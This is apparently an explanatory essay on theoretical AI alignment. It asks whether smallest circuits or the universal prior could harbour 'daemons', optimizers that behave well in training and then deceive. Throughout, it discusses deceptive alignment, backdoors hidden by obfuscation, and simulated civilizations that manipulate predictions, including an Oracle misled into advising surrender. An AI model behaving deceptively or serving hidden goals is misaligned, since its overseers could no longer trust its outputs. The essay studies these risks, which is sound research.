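| Intended output or by-product? | The model is intended, but its internal search may not be | By-product | Part of the world being modelled |
| One model or a population? | One model | Usually one or more members of a population | As many as the simulated world contains |
| When does it arise? | In training | While the search runs | While the simulation runs |
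| Would testing the output reveal it? | Yes, if a test separates the two objectives and the model does not play along | Often not, because the results may still be good | Only if it affects the answer in a way the test can detect |

The last row matters most in practice. Developers can test a mesa-optimizer's behaviour because it is the product. In the maze example, one blue door would be enough. Such tests fail against deceptive alignment, but developers can still examine the system's single, fixed set of parameters, as the Sokoban researchers did. By contrast, no test of EURISKO's conjectures would have exposed H59, which was found only through close monitoring of the program.

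The remedies differ too. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on narrower tasks, or building the search into the system by hand so that the network is less likely to learn one. Neither remedy would have protected the records that H59 exploited. Checking a network thoroughly at the end of training also wouldn't rule out agents that appear only when it runs, such as the characters a language model can adopt in response to a prompt.

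## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain a daemon

A daemon that does a task well only in order to survive has to work out that doing well serves its aim. This takes extra computation, which a system that simply did the task would not need. So a search that kept only the solution using the least computation might never produce such a daemon. In May 2018 Paul Christiano asked in *Open question*, an informal post that drew a long discussion, whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a daemon. Christiano suspected that it could not, but later found an argument against this reasonably convincing.

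### Circuits and the question

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns one string of bits into another. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. Four gates can control a staircase lamp with two switches, *a* and *b*, so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up: (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*). The size of a circuit is its number of gates.

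These circuits have no loops, and every gate operates once per run. An ordinary program can skip code it doesn't need for a particular input, but a circuit must contain the gates for every case, and they all count towards its size. A daemon's planning would therefore make the circuit bigger even if it rarely affected the output.

Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. Let *D* be a probability distribution over inputs *x*, and let *R*(*x*, *y*) be a reward between −1 and 1 for answering *x* with *y*. As defined in the discussion, a circuit *C* solves the problem if the expected value of *R*(*x*, *C*(*x*)), with *x* drawn from *D*, is at least 0. The smallest circuit is the one that reaches this threshold with the fewest gates.

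One suggested test case gives a circuit a random whole number from an enormous range, with a reward of 1 for answering with the next prime number and −1 for anything else. The circuit passes if it is right at least half the time. However, the definition also allows harmful tasks. A reward that favoured catastrophic answers would produce a dangerous circuit with or without a daemon, and it is hard to state an assumption that rules out such rewards.

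### Why a daemon looks wasteful

Suppose the smallest circuit for a prediction task contains an agent that wants something other than accurate prediction, but predicts well because only good predictors survive. For each input it considers whether to predict well, and in training the answer is always yes. Christiano argues that another circuit could replace this reasoning with a fixed "yes". That circuit would be smaller and would predict just as well, so the original was not the smallest. The new circuit would also be safer, because it could never decide against predicting well. Jessica Taylor had explored a similar intuition, that the agent must already contain a smaller circuit that does its useful work.

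*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on hidden changes that make a system misbehave on particular inputs, illustrates the saving. It compares two functions of a string of bits. One outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The other, which has the backdoor, does the same except on one input, a string of 1s that ends in 0. For 100 bits, the first function takes one AND gate, while the backdoored function takes at least 99 two-input gates because it depends on every bit. If the exceptional input never appears in training, the two functions do equally well there, and the smallest circuit computes the clean one.

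Wei Dai pointed out that keeping a circuit small might favour upstream daemons, such as a person who simply likes food. A built-in liking takes less reasoning, and so fewer gates, than working everything out from the goal of spreading genes. Christiano agreed and restricted the argument to downstream daemons, which have to reason that doing well serves their ends.

### Obstacles to a proof

Nobody has defined "daemon" precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. One participant in the discussion considered defining a circuit as containing a daemon if it does more optimization than the task requires. But suppose the task is to imitate, approximately, an agent that makes random mistakes. The smallest adequate circuit would leave out the mistakes, because memorizing them takes gates. It would then pursue the agent's goals better than the agent does, so by this definition it would contain a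 daemon even though nothing had gone wrong.

Christiano expected better concepts to come from working on the problem. He thought a theorem would have to exclude tasks with goal-directed agents built into them, because otherwise the answer is trivial. For example, if the task is to simulate any program that the input describes, even the smallest circuit will simulate a person when the input describes a program that does so.

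Obfuscation is another obstacle to proving that the smallest circuit contains no daemon. The natural proof would give a procedure for turning any circuit that contains a daemon into a smaller circuit that does the same job. But a daemon's reasoning may be mixed in with the useful calculations, or even cryptographically scrambled, in which case no efficient procedure could separate them.

The 2024 paper proves a closely related result about a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function and then receives a random input, the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing it on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the changed function with the trigger, and must tell which.

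With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always win if ε is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* measures how flexible the class of functions is. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a quick check is enough, because a trigger tends to land in an unusually deep branch. But for general circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker uses an obfuscator, a program that rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it started from.

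Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network might well be obfuscated in a looser sense. They note that a defender with the construction's secret key could easily spot the trigger. Developers have the whole record of a network's training, which might help them in a similar way.

Obfuscation rules out an efficient recipe for finding a smaller circuit, but the conjecture is only that one exists. Mathematicians often prove that something exists without finding it. For example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, yes-or-no functions of ten bits. If each gate is one of three types and takes at most two inputs, chosen from the ten input bits and the other gates, there are only roughly 10²⁵⁰ circuits of 60 gates. Almost all the functions therefore need more than 60 gates, but the count doesn't identify any of them. A proof about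 daemons could be equally indirect, or could use a recipe that is hopelessly slow, such as trying every smaller circuit. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) reports that no known algorithm for finding smallest circuits is significantly better than this kind of brute force.

The smallest circuit might also be hard to inspect, even with all the waste removed. Suppose a procedure replaced any circuit with the smallest one that behaves identically, settling ties by a fixed rule. It would turn any two circuits with the same behaviour into the same circuit, so nobody could tell which one it had started from. Except for being far too slow, this procedure would meet the definition of an obfuscator.

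### Predicting an agent that changes its behaviour

Some proposed counterexamples involve circuits that predict agents. In one, a player trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves. The opponent knows which games are used for training, and in those games it imitates another agent that looks for strategies whose best reply is most open to a counterattack. The smallest accurate circuit must reproduce this second agent. The player wins the training games but loses later ones, when the opponent exploits the replies the player has learned. The circuit contains an optimizer that works against its user, but the user asked for a model of an adversary, so this seems to be the kind of task Christiano wanted to exclude.

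In another counterexample, the task is to predict Christiano. The input is a question and a number *n*, up to a limit *k*, and the circuit must output what Christiano would say after *n* steps of thought. The obvious design chains *k* copies of a one-step simulator and adds a selector that picks the answer from step *n*. Dropping the selector and always using the last answer saves gates. This would normally cause errors, but suppose Christiano resolves never to change his answer after step *n* if the question could have come from training. The smaller circuit then predicts perfectly in training. On other questions, the simulated Christiano can use the extra steps to pursue other plans.

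Suppose one step takes a million gates, answers are 1,000 bits long, and *k* is 10. A selector for ten such answers takes about 27,000 gates, so dropping it reduces the circuit from 10,027,000 gates to 10,000,000. But a reader pointed out that a single copy of the simulator would be even smaller. If the extra steps never change the answer, the answer after one step is already right, and a million gates are enough.

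This reply fails for a different set of training questions. Suppose some questions need ten steps and always come with *n* = 10, while the rest need only one step and come with any *n*. The circuit now needs all ten copies but still doesn't need the selector, so the simulated person has nine spare steps on every one-step question.

It might be possible to shrink this circuit further by removing the part of the simulated person that recognizes training questions. The participant who proposed the example thought this would be hard if the person were a neural network, because that part would still contribute to the result in ways that looked like noise. But if a smaller circuit exists, the one with the schemer isn't the smallest, however hard the smaller one is to find. The example therefore shows how a smallest circuit might contain a daemon, without establishing that any does.

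### A circuit that learns

Evan Hubinger made a more influential argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019). He considers tasks such as classifying an image from some labelled examples. A circuit that has to handle many such tasks could store a solution to each, but every solution adds gates. A learning algorithm takes the same number of gates however many tasks there are. If the learner takes ten million gates and each stored solution takes 1,000, the learner is smaller once there are more than 10,000 tasks.

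For each task, the learner searches for a model that does well on the examples and then runs it. Selecting for a small outer circuit doesn't require this inner model to be small or fast. A quick search finds models that are easy to reach, which Hubinger expected to be simple ones. On a complex enough task, he thought the simplest successful model would probably be a powerful optimizer with a simple goal, and few simple goals match what the designers want. If the learner finds a deceptive model on even one task, the smallest circuit behaves deceptively on that task.

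The formal version merges many tasks into one. It treats each task as a set of states, the actions available in them, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. The merged task starts in a randomly chosen original task and stays there. A circuit's expected reward on the merged task is its average reward on the originals, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given average on the originals is also the smallest that reaches that expected reward on the merged task. If that circuit is deceptive on one of the original tasks, it is also deceptive on the merged one.

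A reader noticed that this proof would work equally well for any property other than deception, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof therefore shows only that a set of tasks whose smallest circuit misbehaves can be turned into a single task of that kind. The rest of the argument depends on the premises that the smallest circuit would learn solutions instead of containing them, and that some of those solutions would be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and said that the discussion of search was there to make the premises plausible.

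Another reader doubted that the smallest circuit would learn. Engineers use machine learning because they cannot write down the solution directly, the reader argued, but the smallest circuit is selected from all possible circuits, including those nobody could find. If it would leave out deception as unnecessary, it should leave out learning for the same reason. Hubinger replied that if the task were to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, and the collection of functions were large enough, it seems hard to do better than a general method such as gradient descent. The reader accepted that a pure table of answers would need a larger circuit than a general search, but still expected very good heuristics to need a smaller one.

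An example from the 2018 discussion gives Hubinger some support. Suppose a task can require up to ten solutions to problem A and up to ten to problem B, but never more than 12 in total. Separate circuits of 1,000 gates each would take 20,000 gates. Twelve units that could each solve either problem would take only 15,600, if each needed 1,300 gates including the switching. General-purpose machinery can therefore save gates even when special-purpose solutions are available. But a unit that handles two problems is still far from a learner that trains its own models.

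### Christiano's later view

In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to the original question, but he kept open the narrower question of whether the search for small circuits can itself cause deception, or whether something else is always the cause. In Hubinger's example, the deception seems to be caused by the inner search, which did not select for small circuits.

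If the search for small circuits is safe, we might be able to get a model to use the same kind of search internally. Christiano imagined a model that comes from a safe search but uses an unsafe one to train a forecaster, X, on a small set of data. An evaluator has to judge X's long-range forecast but can't check it directly. Suppose the model could have used a safe search to train another forecaster, X\*, that does equally well on the data. An evaluator who understands the case for safe search will trust X\* where the two disagree, so the evaluation pushes the model towards the safe method.

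This requires safe search to be competitive with unsafe search. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether the approach could be applied at every level, but he did not see Hubinger's counterexample as a reason to abandon it.

### Small, fast and simple

Christiano's post refers sometimes to the smallest circuit and sometimes to the fastest way to solve a problem, but these can be very different. To check whether 1,024 bits are all 1, a circuit can combine them one after another or in pairs, like a knockout tournament. Both designs use 1,023 AND gates, but the longest path through the circuit, called its depth, is 1,023 gates in the first design and ten in the second. A table of answers to every 30-bit question can also be shallow, but it needs about a billion entries. A program that tries every possible solution can be very short and still run for centuries.

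*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this work, states the conjecture for four measures: circuit size, circuit depth, average running time and maximum running time. A speed prior is a built-in preference for solutions that use less computation, and a daemon can get around it in different ways depending on which measure is penalized. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes similar distinctions, and its author does not fully accept Hubinger's proof.

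| What training penalizes | What it favours | Where a daemon might still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Compact rules, however long they run | A short, powerful optimizer with a simple goal |
| Circuit size | Circuits without unnecessary gates | A model that the circuit learns as it runs |
| Circuit depth | Stored answers and parallel calculation | Reasoning that runs alongside the task |
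| Maximum running time | Programs with no very slow cases | Spare time on easier inputs |
| Average running time | Shortcuts for common inputs | Extra calculation on rare inputs |

Penalizing description length gives the least protection, because it doesn't limit how long a program can run. In 2018, Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for the universal prior, which favours short programs regardless of their running time.

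Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, favours penalizing a program's average running time rather than its maximum. Suppose a program takes 1,000 steps on each of 9,999 inputs and a million steps on one hard input. A deceptive version could spend 500 extra steps on every input except the hard one without increasing the maximum, but the average would rise from about 1,100 steps to about 1,600.

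A speed penalty does less to discourage deceptive models if they have memory. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger points out that such a model could work out once what training rewards, store the result and look it up from then on. The lookup would then be the only thing making it slower than an honest model.

Favouring speed can also produce worse programs even if no daemon is involved. Hubinger gives the example of spheres bouncing around in a box, where each sphere meets only its neighbours during training. With 100 spheres, a program that checks only neighbours is faster than one that checks all 4,950 pairs, and it makes no mistakes in training, but it fails once the spheres mix. A preference for short programs would favour a general rule that covers any pair. More varied training data would reduce the problem.

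### Why a fast search may find a slow program

The main difficulty, which Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee", is that an efficient search need not look for efficient programs. For example, one standard search lists all programs in order, starts a new one each round, and runs every program it has started for one more step per round. If program 5 solves the task in 100 steps and program 2,000 solves it in ten, the search finds program 5 first, because program 5 finishes before program 2,000 starts.

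If the search starts one program per round, program 5 finishes in round 104, after a total of 5,460 steps of computation. If it starts 100 programs per round, program 2,000 finishes first, in round 29, but the search has used 43,500 steps by then. Program 2,000 takes 90 fewer steps than program 5 each time it runs, so it must run 423 times to make up for the extra searching. A penalty on total computation would favour program 5 if the circuit was going to use the program only a few times.

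The 2022 review describes an attempt to solve the problem by adjusting how quickly such a search starts new programs, but the results changed too abruptly to be informative. Another attempt restricted circuits to tree shapes, in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate, but these circuits seemed too limited for interesting tasks. The review adds that much of the work on speed priors relies on informal reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a proof since the review that settles Christiano's narrower question.

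### Penalizing computation in real networks

Developers normally fix a neural network's size and depth before training, so gradient descent does not choose among circuits of different sizes. Critics of Hubinger's analyses have therefore argued that results about smallest circuits do not apply to neural networks. Hubinger replied that the analysis can be limited to algorithms of a fixed size. Christiano never thought the question had much practical importance in itself, because realistic training methods strongly favour simple solutions. He chose it because people have unusually strong intuitions about it, and he hoped the concepts would carry over to more important problems.

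Developers could penalize size by choosing the smallest network that fits the training data, but that network may perform poorly on new data. In experiments on "double descent", performance on new data gets worse as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then improves as the network grows further. Hubinger took this as evidence against penalizing total computation. Penalizing depth looks less harmful to performance, because networks with very different width-to-depth ratios can perform equally well. Colognese's proposals include growing a network slowly until it performs well enough and rewarding it for finishing early. According to the review, methods like these probably could not compete with ordinary training.

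Jacot suggests, in a paper revised in March 2026, that ordinary training may be more closely connected to small circuits than the critics assume. The paper covers residual networks, a common design in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. When the number of gates needed to approximate a function grows faster than 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks, a certain measure of the network's parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit. In such cases, the set of functions that circuits can approximate at a given rate also becomes convex, which roughly means that mixtures of these functions are not much harder to compute. Gradient descent might therefore reach a good solution without getting trapped, but Jacot has not proved that it does.

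Even if training minimized Jacot's measure perfectly, the resulting circuit could be roughly the square of the smallest possible size, so a task that needs only 1,000 gates might get a circuit with a million. Christiano's argument applies only to the smallest circuit, and the extra gates could leave plenty of room for a daemon.

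## Simulated civilizations inside the universal prior

The universal prior is a rule for prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, however long they take to run. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that some of the shortest programs would contain civilizations, and that these civilizations might learn to manipulate the predictions. They would arise without anyone intending it, because some programs model worlds with people in them.

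### Prediction by weighing programs

Ray Solomonoff introduced the rule, also known as the Solomonoff prior, in the 1960s. To predict the next bit of a sequence, it uses every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far, and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes the total weight behind a string *x* as

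*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1. The name for this method is Solomonoff induction, and it amounts to a weighted vote among programs.

Suppose the bits so far are 0101 and only three programs produce them. Two of them, 5 and 7 bits long, continue with a 0, and the third, 8 bits long, continues with a 1. The three programs' weights are 1/32, 1/128 and 1/256, so the probability of a 0 is 10/11, or about 91%. If the next bit is a 1, the first two programs drop out, and the third determines every later prediction.

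The method is attractive because it can learn any pattern that a computer could produce. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), its predictions become accurate after enough observations if the data come from a computable source. But no computer can carry it out exactly. There are also many universal priors, because a program's length depends on the programming language. The usual replies are that computers can approximate the method and that different versions converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies are incompatible, because computable approximations lose this convergence.

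### Christiano's argument

Christiano imagined someone who records a camera's output, uses the universal prior to predict what comes next, and bases important decisions on the predictions. Many programs could produce the recording. Xu (2020) restates the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using the example of predicting what a person will type. A program could make this prediction by simulating the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

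A program that simulates a whole universe can be shorter than one that simulates only a planet, because the universe's starting conditions may be much simpler than the planet's current state. Xu shows how an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one by inventing a version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a command to run it. Any safety features of the new language would be useless, because nearly every short program would bypass them.

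The argument has six steps:

1. Very short programs can run universes with simple laws. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes and gradually spreads.
3. Some of the inhabitants work out their physics, notice that their universe has a short description, and realize that it must carry weight in the universal prior.
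4. They work out which places in their universe a short program would be most likely to read its output from, and take control of those places.
5. They use them to broadcast data that predictors in other universes are likely to have seen. Where the broadcast matches, the program that contains them keeps its weight.
6. At an important moment, they broadcast something false that will lead the predictor's users to do what they want.

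Xu calls the prior malign because agents with their own preferences could influence its predictions. An obvious target would be a decision about which program to write and run next, since the simulated agents could try to get their own program chosen.

Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to describe a universe that gives rise to such agents. Describing the Game of Life, a starting pattern and a rule for reading a cell would take about 16 bytes. Half of that is for the starting pattern, which Xu supposes would fit in a square of 8 × 8 cells. Nobody knows whether any pattern that small leads to intelligent life.

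The agents would be downstream daemons in Christiano's sense, since they predict well only to serve a further aim. Their only influence is through the bits their own program outputs. They cannot alter other programs or the weights, so they have less write access than EURISKO's H59.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then switch to misleading its user without being longer than one that never switches, because its code doesn't need to specify the switch. The program contains only the laws of a universe, its starting conditions and an output rule, and the universe's inhabitants decide when to mislead.

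### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on a few bits. Suppose the honest program simulates our universe and reads the camera, while the manipulated program simulates an alien universe and reads one of the aliens' broadcasts. The aliens don't know which predictor they are trying to manipulate, so they send 2¹⁰⁰ different broadcasts, each imitating the data of a different predictor. The manipulated program then needs 100 bits to specify the broadcast that matches our data.

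| Part of the program | Honest program | Manipulated program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 110 bits | 60 bits |
| Where to read the output | 90 bits | 30 bits |
| Which broadcast to read | – | 100 bits |
| Total | 200 bits | 190 bits |

A difference of *k* bits in length changes the odds by a factor of 2ᵏ. The manipulated program is ten bits shorter, so it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the honest one. Both programs make the same predictions until the aliens choose to mislead. When they do, the rule gives the false prediction a probability of 99.9%, if no other programs matter. If the aliens had sent 2¹²⁰ broadcasts, their program would be ten bits longer than the honest one, and the false prediction would get only 0.1%.

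The output location adds to the length of both programs. A camera is an arbitrary object on one planet among many, so the honest program needs many bits to locate it. The aliens can broadcast from places that are easy to describe, but they still have to find the right data to broadcast. If the camera could be described in 70 bits instead of 90, the honest program would be ten bits shorter than the aliens' program.

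The aliens can reduce the number of broadcasts by ignoring useless predictors. They would concentrate on versions of the universal prior that happen to describe their own universe briefly. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use such a version, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand matters enough to manipulate. Together these would save about 30 to 40 bits. The saving from the choice of version is known in the debate as the "anthropic update". Without both savings, the aliens in the example would need 130 to 140 bits to pick out our data, and the honest program would win easily.

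Comparing two programs can also mislead, because many longer programs can together have as much weight as one shorter program. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a participant asks why a copy of Earth that aliens control would ever get more weight than an Earth they never touch, and wonders whether this is because there are many such copies. About a thousand manipulated programs of 200 bits each would together have as much weight as a single program of 190 bits.

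### The limit on total error

Solomonoff induction has a limit on its total error, which seems like a strong reason not to worry. The probability it assigns to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each bit, given the bits before it. In the example, the honest program alone contributes 2⁻²⁰⁰ to the weight of the true sequence, so this product can never fall below 2⁻²⁰⁰. Each true bit that gets a probability of only 1/1,024 multiplies the product by 2⁻¹⁰, so the rule can make at most 20 mistakes that bad, however long it runs.

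A manipulated program also loses all its weight the first time it outputs a wrong bit, because it no longer reproduces the data, so the aliens get only one false prediction per program. A reviewer of Xu's post concluded that with enough data, no manipulator can keep any influence over a computable world.

But the limit does not control when the mistakes happen, and a single mistake at the right moment could be enough. The limit may also be loose. Xu thinks the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information. If the shortest honest program were that long, the limit would allow about 800,000 mistakes of the same size.

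Some false predictions would also go undetected. If the aliens' broadcast implies that a plan would end in disaster, people using the predictions will probably drop the plan and never find out whether the prediction was true. The guarantee also assumes that the data come from a computable source. The reviewer pointed out that this assumption fails when the predictions influence later events, because those events then depend on a rule that no computer can carry out.

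### Could the simulators find the output and afford the work?

Michael Cohen, who debated the argument with Christiano in 2021, doubted that people inside a program could know how it produces its output. In one formal version, the program calculates on some tapes and writes its output on another, and the contents of the calculation tapes give no evidence about what appears on the output tape. In Cohen's example, there are 80 possible output instructions, and each might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible rules, and the inhabitants would have no reason to prefer any one of them. A place that seems special to them may have no connection to the output.

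Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't have to find the right rule, because they can use many channels at once, and a rule that reads one particular camera on Earth is also very unusual. If one output rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reads the camera and one in 2⁶⁰⁰ reads the highest-energy events in the universe, an advanced civilization that staged such events would control 2⁴⁰⁰ times as many rules as read the camera. This answers the objection that the aliens' guesses will mostly be wrong, since most rules for reading our universe would miss the camera too. But the argument relies on made-up numbers, and nobody has calculated the real ones for any universe.

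The aliens may also be unable to control what the simplest rules read. A rule might read a cell from the first step, long before life appears, or at every step, too fast for any machine to set its value. Xu answers that the aliens' channel only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well. A rule that starts reading after an enormous number of steps can still be short if that number is easy to describe. The aliens could also work out their whole message in advance and then broadcast it quickly, if their physics allows it.

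The universal prior does not penalize programs for using a lot of computing power, but the aliens would need a great deal of it to simulate other universes and learn who uses the prior and for what. Xu thinks the effort might still be worthwhile because the same research would help them influence many universes. This argument is less convincing if a decision depends on small historical details, because the aliens would then need a very precise simulation of each target.

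Xu suggests a possible defence based on this weakness. The users could let detailed historical data determine which version of the universal prior they use. Aliens would have to simulate all that history to learn which version it was, and without knowing it they would lose the anthropic update. The defence might fail against aliens with enough computing power, or against groups of civilizations that divided the possible versions among themselves.

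### Rival manipulators

Different civilizations would want different things, so their influence might cancel out. If they expected this, they might not try to exert any. Xu gives two reasons why their influence might not cancel out. A program's weight falls so quickly with its length that a single civilization may dominate any given version of the prior, and civilizations with different values may care about different decisions.

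Even 100 equally powerful rivals could avoid a stalemate if each tried to influence a decision with a probability of 1%. Each would then get about a hundredth of the gains on average. They would have to reach this arrangement without communicating, each working out what the others would do. That is a lot to expect of civilizations in separate universes, but the predictor might still be under outside influence if only some of them followed the arrangement.

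The contest could also disappear if everyone concludes that the universal prior is malign, because nobody would then use it for important decisions and manipulating it would bring no reward. Xu notes that this fails if some civilizations have enormous computing power and start relying on a close approximation of the prior before they notice the problem.

### A shorter explanation without simulators

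Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider how the argument applies to imitation learners, systems that predict what a person would do and then do it. In such a system, a false prediction at the right moment becomes a harmful action. They point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation. They therefore want strong evidence for any claim that a good imitator would do this. They also note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems that people will build.

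Cohen and Hutter's main objection is that the aliens are unnecessary. To match our data, the aliens have to choose targets from a range of important and exploitable systems. A program could draw from the same range directly, without simulating anyone who might later lie. Cohen and Hutter argue that this program would be shorter, because it doesn't have to specify beings who are intelligent, interested in distant universes and willing to devote resources to a scheme they can never check.

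In the worked example, the manipulated program uses 90 bits to specify the alien universe and its output location before it picks out our data. If a direct description of "important and exploitable data" takes 60 bits, the direct program is 30 bits shorter and has about a billion times the weight. If the description takes 120 bits instead, the manipulated program is 30 bits shorter and has the same advantage.

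In the earlier debate, Cohen estimated the real figures. He allowed 18 bits for a universe that produces intelligent life, 18 for one that has not yet started its output, 40 for the inhabitants to guess the channel, 15 for them to decide to imitate important predictors, and 5 for them to turn against the user later. The total is 96 bits, compared with 30 for the direct program. He later lowered the 40 to 25, leaving a gap of 51 bits. But the comparison remains uncertain, because he thought that with more reflection his estimate for the direct program might be anywhere from 18 to 100 bits.

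Christiano thought the direct description would be long, because a program that looks for people who rely on the universal prior has to describe that prior, and describing a computing language within itself can take more bits than describing a simple universe. He also thought that any program that searches for important data would have a simpler counterpart that searches for signals civilizations had deliberately left. Cohen replied that the simulated agents face the same overhead. They agreed that the outcome depends on the exact lengths of the descriptions.

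Cohen and Hutter add that if the alien explanation were simpler, we should believe it about our own world. That conclusion would be uncomfortable, but it wouldn't necessarily mean the prior is mistaken.

### Why Wyeth took the argument more seriously

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument on the grounds that if correct reasoning from the universal prior implies that the reasoner may be in a simulation, then people should take that possibility seriously too, and there is no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth describes giving up part of this view after discussions at a conference.

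The universal prior favors simulators because Solomonoff induction does not treat the predictor as part of the world. A person knows that whatever is making the prediction must be a brain or a computer. The universal prior does not include this assumption, so it does not favor a robot's camera over the inside of a star as the source of the data. A program that predicts the data without simulators needs bits to specify that they come from a robot's camera. Simulators would only be interested in decision-makers, so a program that contains them needs almost no extra bits for some of this information. The preference for simulators comes from leaving out something we know, so we have no reason to copy it.

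Wyeth calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Wei Dai, whose 2003 message anticipated the idea of daemons, considered a simple case in which the two share the same laws of physics but may have different starting conditions. If Adversaria ran a trillion copies of Predictoria, each copy might need a program about as long as the original's. Together the copies would have a trillion times the original's weight, equivalent to shortening the program by about 40 bits. Dai added that this requires advanced civilizations to run such simulations fairly often.

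Wyeth answers that a program for a manipulated copy must also specify when the simulators step in. There are fewer than 2ⁿ descriptions shorter than *n* bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. A predictor that keeps seeing no intervention should eventually conclude that it is not in that kind of simulation. This could take a very long time, though, because about 30 bits are enough to pick out any one moment from a billion.

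The argument also requires Adversaria to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care about universes they can never visit, and may have to coordinate with rivals they can barely reason about. Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple. Wyeth no longer considers the argument obviously flawed, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

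One reader suggested that the predictor could protect itself by never responding to simulators' attempts to influence it, since they would have no reason to try if they target only those who respond. Another reader objected that the predictor needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose such a policy. Those beliefs come from the prior, and the predictor cannot distinguish the manipulated ones from the rest.

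### The simulation argument without Solomonoff

David Matolcsi (2024) thinks the universal prior is a distraction. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes an honest, superintelligent Oracle that humans consult during a conflict with an alien civilization. They ask how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

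By any ordinary calculation, war is the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that simulations of an Oracle at a decisive moment take little compute, so there are probably many more of them than real cases. The simulators most likely want to influence real Oracles, and the Oracle calculates that their values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humans'. They would therefore make the simulated president approve of surrender. The Oracle therefore reports that surrender is more likely to lead to approval.

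Matolcsi gives two reasons why this goes wrong. First, the Oracle may think that only its own observations are simulated, whereas a farmer on the border has much less reason to suspect that anyone would simulate a farmer to influence an Oracle. Second, and more importantly, the humans asked for a probability when they cared about expected value. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated cases for every real one, but the real decision affects a million times as much as each simulated one. The chance of being in the real case is about 0.1%, yet the real case matters 1,000 times as much as all the simulated ones together.

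Matolcsi returns to the universal prior by supposing that the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many real cases and infinitely many simulated ones, so the Oracle needs another way to compare them. If it gives more weight to cases with shorter descriptions, this is Christiano's argument. The simulators gain influence because their simulation has a short description, and they no longer need to run many simulations.

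This account of how the predictions go wrong seems right, but it omits a difference that matters for daemons. In Christiano's version, the calculation contains the civilization and runs it in full. Matolcsi's Oracle only has to reason about what simulators would probably want. No agent has to exist inside the Oracle, so searching its computations for one might find nothing, even though its advice served someone else's values.

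A reviewer of Xu's post gave a similar example, in which wizards summon an extremely intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid, and decides the best explanation is that it is in a simulation focused on it, so it tries to please the simulators. The reviewer thought this could happen to any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses directly about its own observations, and can reason well about which civilizations are likely to exist. On this view, the best protection is to design AI systems that treat themselves as part of the world.

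Another participant found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in such an argument, because the whole way of thinking could always be mistaken. The reviewer answered that such caution might not be enough, because the simulation hypothesis could pass any reasonable probability threshold if it explained many details that the true hypothesis left unexplained.

### Predictors with limited computation

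Real systems cannot run these programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* mentions practical approximations such as context tree weighting, which combines many simple models of how each bit depends on the bits before it. These models are all too small to simulate a civilization. A language model does too little calculation for each word to simulate billions of years of alien history, even if its training mathematically resembles Solomonoff induction.

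*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement learners that training keeps close to a purely predictive model. They are therefore not pure imitators, and the case for the safety of imitation learners does not directly cover them, even if it succeeds against Christiano's argument.

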